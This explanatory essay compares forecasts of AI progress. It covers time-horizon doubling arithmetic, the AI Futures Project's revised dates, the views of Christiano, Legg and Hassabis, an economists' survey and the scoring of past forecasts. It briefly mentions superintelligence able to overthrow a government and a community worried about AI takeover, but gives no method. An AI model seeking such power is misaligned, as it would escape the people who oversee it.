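A forecast of AI progress has five parts: the event being forecast, the starting data, the growth curve, the effect of AI on AI research, and an allowance for real-world delays. When two forecasts disagree, changing one part at a time shows how much each part contributes to the difference.

Take as the event an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Suppose the 80% time horizon was 4 hours in March 2026. If it doubles every D months, and benchmarks overstate performance on real work by a factor F, the wait in months is

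D × log₂(167F/4).

With no discount for real work, F is 1 and the horizon must double 5.4 times. Applying Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work adds another 5.0 doublings.

| Assumptions | 3.5-month doublings | 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, steady doubling | 19 months (October 2027) | 38 months (May 2029) |
| Benchmark tasks, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 15 months (June 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
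| Real work, steady doubling | 37 months (April 2029) | 73 months (April 2032) |
| Real work, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 23 months (February 2028) | 47 months (February 2030) |

The starting data matter least. Starting from METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview adds only one to three months to the forecast.

With steady doubling, the earliest and latest dates are 54 months apart. Slower doubling adds 19 months on benchmark tasks and 36 on real work. The 33-fold discount adds 18 months if doubling is fast and 35 if it is slow. Averaged over the two orders in which these assumptions can be changed, each accounts for about half of the gap. The table represents feedback by shrinking doubling times. Feedback matters most for the distant dates because it has longer to compound.

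Adoption can add a further delay after the AI exists. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that this delay could be short, because a sufficiently capable AI could install itself in a company's systems and train the staff, work that now slows the adoption of software. It also argues that regulation could still hold adoption back for more than three years.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

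Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and other authors' medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030.

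The group has since changed its dates several times, and has also changed the event it forecasts.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later than 2028 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Over a year earlier than before |
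| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. News outlets reported this as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence and quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said many others had also moved to later dates as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

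In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the change. The group had shortened its assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. That alone shortens the time needed for ten doublings by 10 to 15 months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in forecasting from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift minus 1, which is the extra output that AI provides. On this measure, going from an uplift of 1.5 to one of 2 is a doubling, because the extra output rises from 50% to 100%.

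Then METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

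Their own model had made this look unlikely. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. This miss should reduce trust in the model. Suppose a reader had equal trust in Kokotajlo's version and in another model that forecast faster progress, and the other model had given the same outcome a 20% chance. The reader's trust in Kokotajlo's version should then fall from 50% to 17%. It should fall less if METR's estimate might be too high.

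The group used several methods to produce the new dates:

| What the method extrapolates | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
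| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree on the next two years, but they are not independent, because several rely on information Anthropic has released about itself, including staff estimates that have been unreliable before. The earliest date has the weakest support. Fewer than 400 of Kokotajlo's 10,000 simulated futures reach METR's figure, and the method forecasts from those few. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, those runs are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion, but they found that the dates move later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

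### Paul Christiano and the founders of DeepMind

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on OpenAI's board, has changed position even more. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, Christiano's estimates were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano saw a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, unless developers slowed down. The two interviews may not concern exactly the same event, but that could hardly explain so large a change.

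Much of Christiano's argument rests on mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers a lecture in which Christiano argued that AI's mathematical advances in October surpassed those of the previous decade. Machine learning could see a similar surge, because it resembles mathematics and companies are investing far more in automating it. Christiano also said there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the expected result is much faster progress within a year or two.

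The comparison between mathematics and AI research is strongest for work that a program can score, such as making training code run faster, and weaker for ideas that researchers have to test on large models. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that a sudden jump is possible, but weak evidence of when it would happen.

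Two forecasts can give different dates for human-level AI without contradicting each other if they define it differently, as those of two Google DeepMind co-founders do. In 2011 Shane Legg gave 2028 as the expected date, reasoning that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, and he has stayed close to that date since. His minimum standard is an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do. Demis Hassabis, who has usually given later dates, wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the creativity behind major scientific discoveries.

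### Normal technology and the economists' survey

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy slowly, mostly because of delays in putting it to use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products and from adoption by organisations, which has its own speed limits. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and work around them, which took decades.

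The essay appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*, and people on both sides later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, so they disagree partly about whether such AI is close. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to lag behind benchmark gains, so rapid gains don't refute their argument. But the argument applies least to AI companies, which can adopt their own inventions almost at once.

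Economists tend to expect slow effects too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

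| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly US growth expected around 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The groups' averages are close together, but people within each group disagree widely. The middle half of AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. Economists were also very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range from 1% to 7% a year.

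The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect modest growth because earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, populations are ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. But even one percentage point of extra growth adds up. At 3.5% a year, the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than at 2.5%.

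Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement about the economy in 2050 came from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from how fast people expected AI to improve. This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on adoption, but it can't explain why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about AI itself.

The survey also has two weaknesses as a guide to the pace of AI. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. It closed in February 2026, and by July the best models often completed software tasks longer than a working day, so the software part of the slow scenario had arrived about four years early. This doesn't rule out the slow scenario as a whole, because the scenarios also cover robots and creative work and require AI to be as cheap and reliable as people.

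### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The table adds a result from an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as a way to track the world view behind *AI 2027*.

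| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
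| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing software) | 88% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 81% |

The forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

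Todd identifies two mistakes that others can avoid. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also thought of gains in benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

These results are strong evidence that people underestimated progress on measurable tasks. They are less informative about the economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on growth and employment by now.

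Scoring a whole scenario is harder. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities in the scenario had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51.

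| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | 65% | 75% | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts | December 2027 | August 2027 | May 2027 |
| Takeoff ends | July 2029 | December 2028 | July 2028 |

All three percentages come from the same results. The 65% is roughly what the group got by averaging over categories, while 75% and 84% are the mean and median of the individual predictions. The group preferred to average over categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Similarly, the time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that the low score for research uplift came mainly from a lower estimate of the starting uplift, rather than from slower growth.

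According to Todd, by August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

Success with technical forecasts may not carry over to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, and came close on the size of the largest training runs. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly did not happen. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Forecasts of the pace of AI increasingly depend on such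 political predictions as governments and companies debate whether to slow it down.

A simple count of correct predictions hides such differences. The State of AI Report (2026) graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is good practice, but a 48% hit rate could come from excellent forecasts of unlikely events or poor forecasts of likely ones. Readers can't tell which unless forecasters attach probabilities to their predictions.

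### Explanations of the disagreement

Different definitions explain less of the disagreement between forecasters than they seem to. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed even about the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it a probability above 50% and Erdil about 20%. Their headline dates of 2027 and 2040 make them look further apart than that, partly because full automation is a different event and partly because a median moves a long way when probability is spread thinly over many years. Mowshowitz falls between them, with a little under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Forecasters can resolve a difference in definitions by answering the same question, but not by gathering more data.

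*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly philosophical, because the two sides have different theories of how technology develops. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that successive curves add up to exponential growth. Sceptics can point to the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from coal production and predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

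The dispute is partly empirical, though, since METR's assessment moved Lifland's median by about three years. But evidence can change both sides' views without bringing them together. Suppose two people put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20% and 50%, then see evidence that is four times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't. They should move to 50% and 80%, which are still 30 points apart. Evidence 30 times as likely would bring them to 88% and 97%. Differences in starting estimates that come from history therefore shrink slowly unless the evidence is very strong.

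How far to trust benchmarks is easier to test. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap is not growing rapidly. In the worked example, a threefold discount adds 5 to 11 months, while Naam's figure adds 18 to 35. They disagree partly because Naam uses an 80% success rate and Redwood uses 50%.

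Redwood Research underestimated how much the time horizon depends on the type of task. It had expected the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long. Combining its two estimates gives a 40- to 60-fold difference between the easiest tasks to check and typical company work, or more than five doublings. Two people can therefore both be right about the time horizon on the tasks they have in mind and still make forecasts that differ by years. A year of results on a fixed set of real company tasks, with human times measured in METR's way, would remove much of this disagreement.

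Private information probably explains some of the recent changes. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also asks why METR's report surprised so many people when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing. One reasonable answer is that outsiders discount what companies say about themselves.

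But the same information doesn't always lead to the same forecast. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed after METR published its report, and Karger and colleagues' AI experts were as divided as any group, though few of them had probably seen unreleased models. Better access would help most in determining the size and causes of Anthropic's acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that both a sceptic and METR's Ajeya Cotra found the published evidence inadequate after Anthropic's redactions.

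Incentives could bias forecasts in either direction. AI companies attract investors by promising rapid progress, and Mother Jones reports that critics are concerned that METR depends on Anthropic for access. The small community that worries most about AI takeover shares many assumptions and personal ties, so its members' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

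The companies' track records limit how much bias we can attribute to them. Todd found that what their leaders predicted for the next six months usually happened in six to 18 months. Most independent forecasters made larger errors in the other direction. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide a harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated the probability at about 6%. More data on AI won't remove the incentives that bias forecasts, but a public record of scored forecasts makes it easier to correct for them.

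AI forecasters might offer a way around human bias on ordinary questions, where Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best people. They did worse on conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year ago, and experts think they are still behind the best people on those. That matters for the most alarming forecasts, which are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. If developers do slow down, nobody can score those forecasts properly.

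Without a slowdown, time will settle part of the dispute. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance in 2027 and 20% in 2028, while another gives 8% and 12%. If 2027 passes without one, the first forecaster should raise the chance for 2028 to 29% (20/70), and the second to 13% (12/92). The gap between their chances of an explosion by the end of 2028 would fall from 30 points to 16, even if neither learned anything else.
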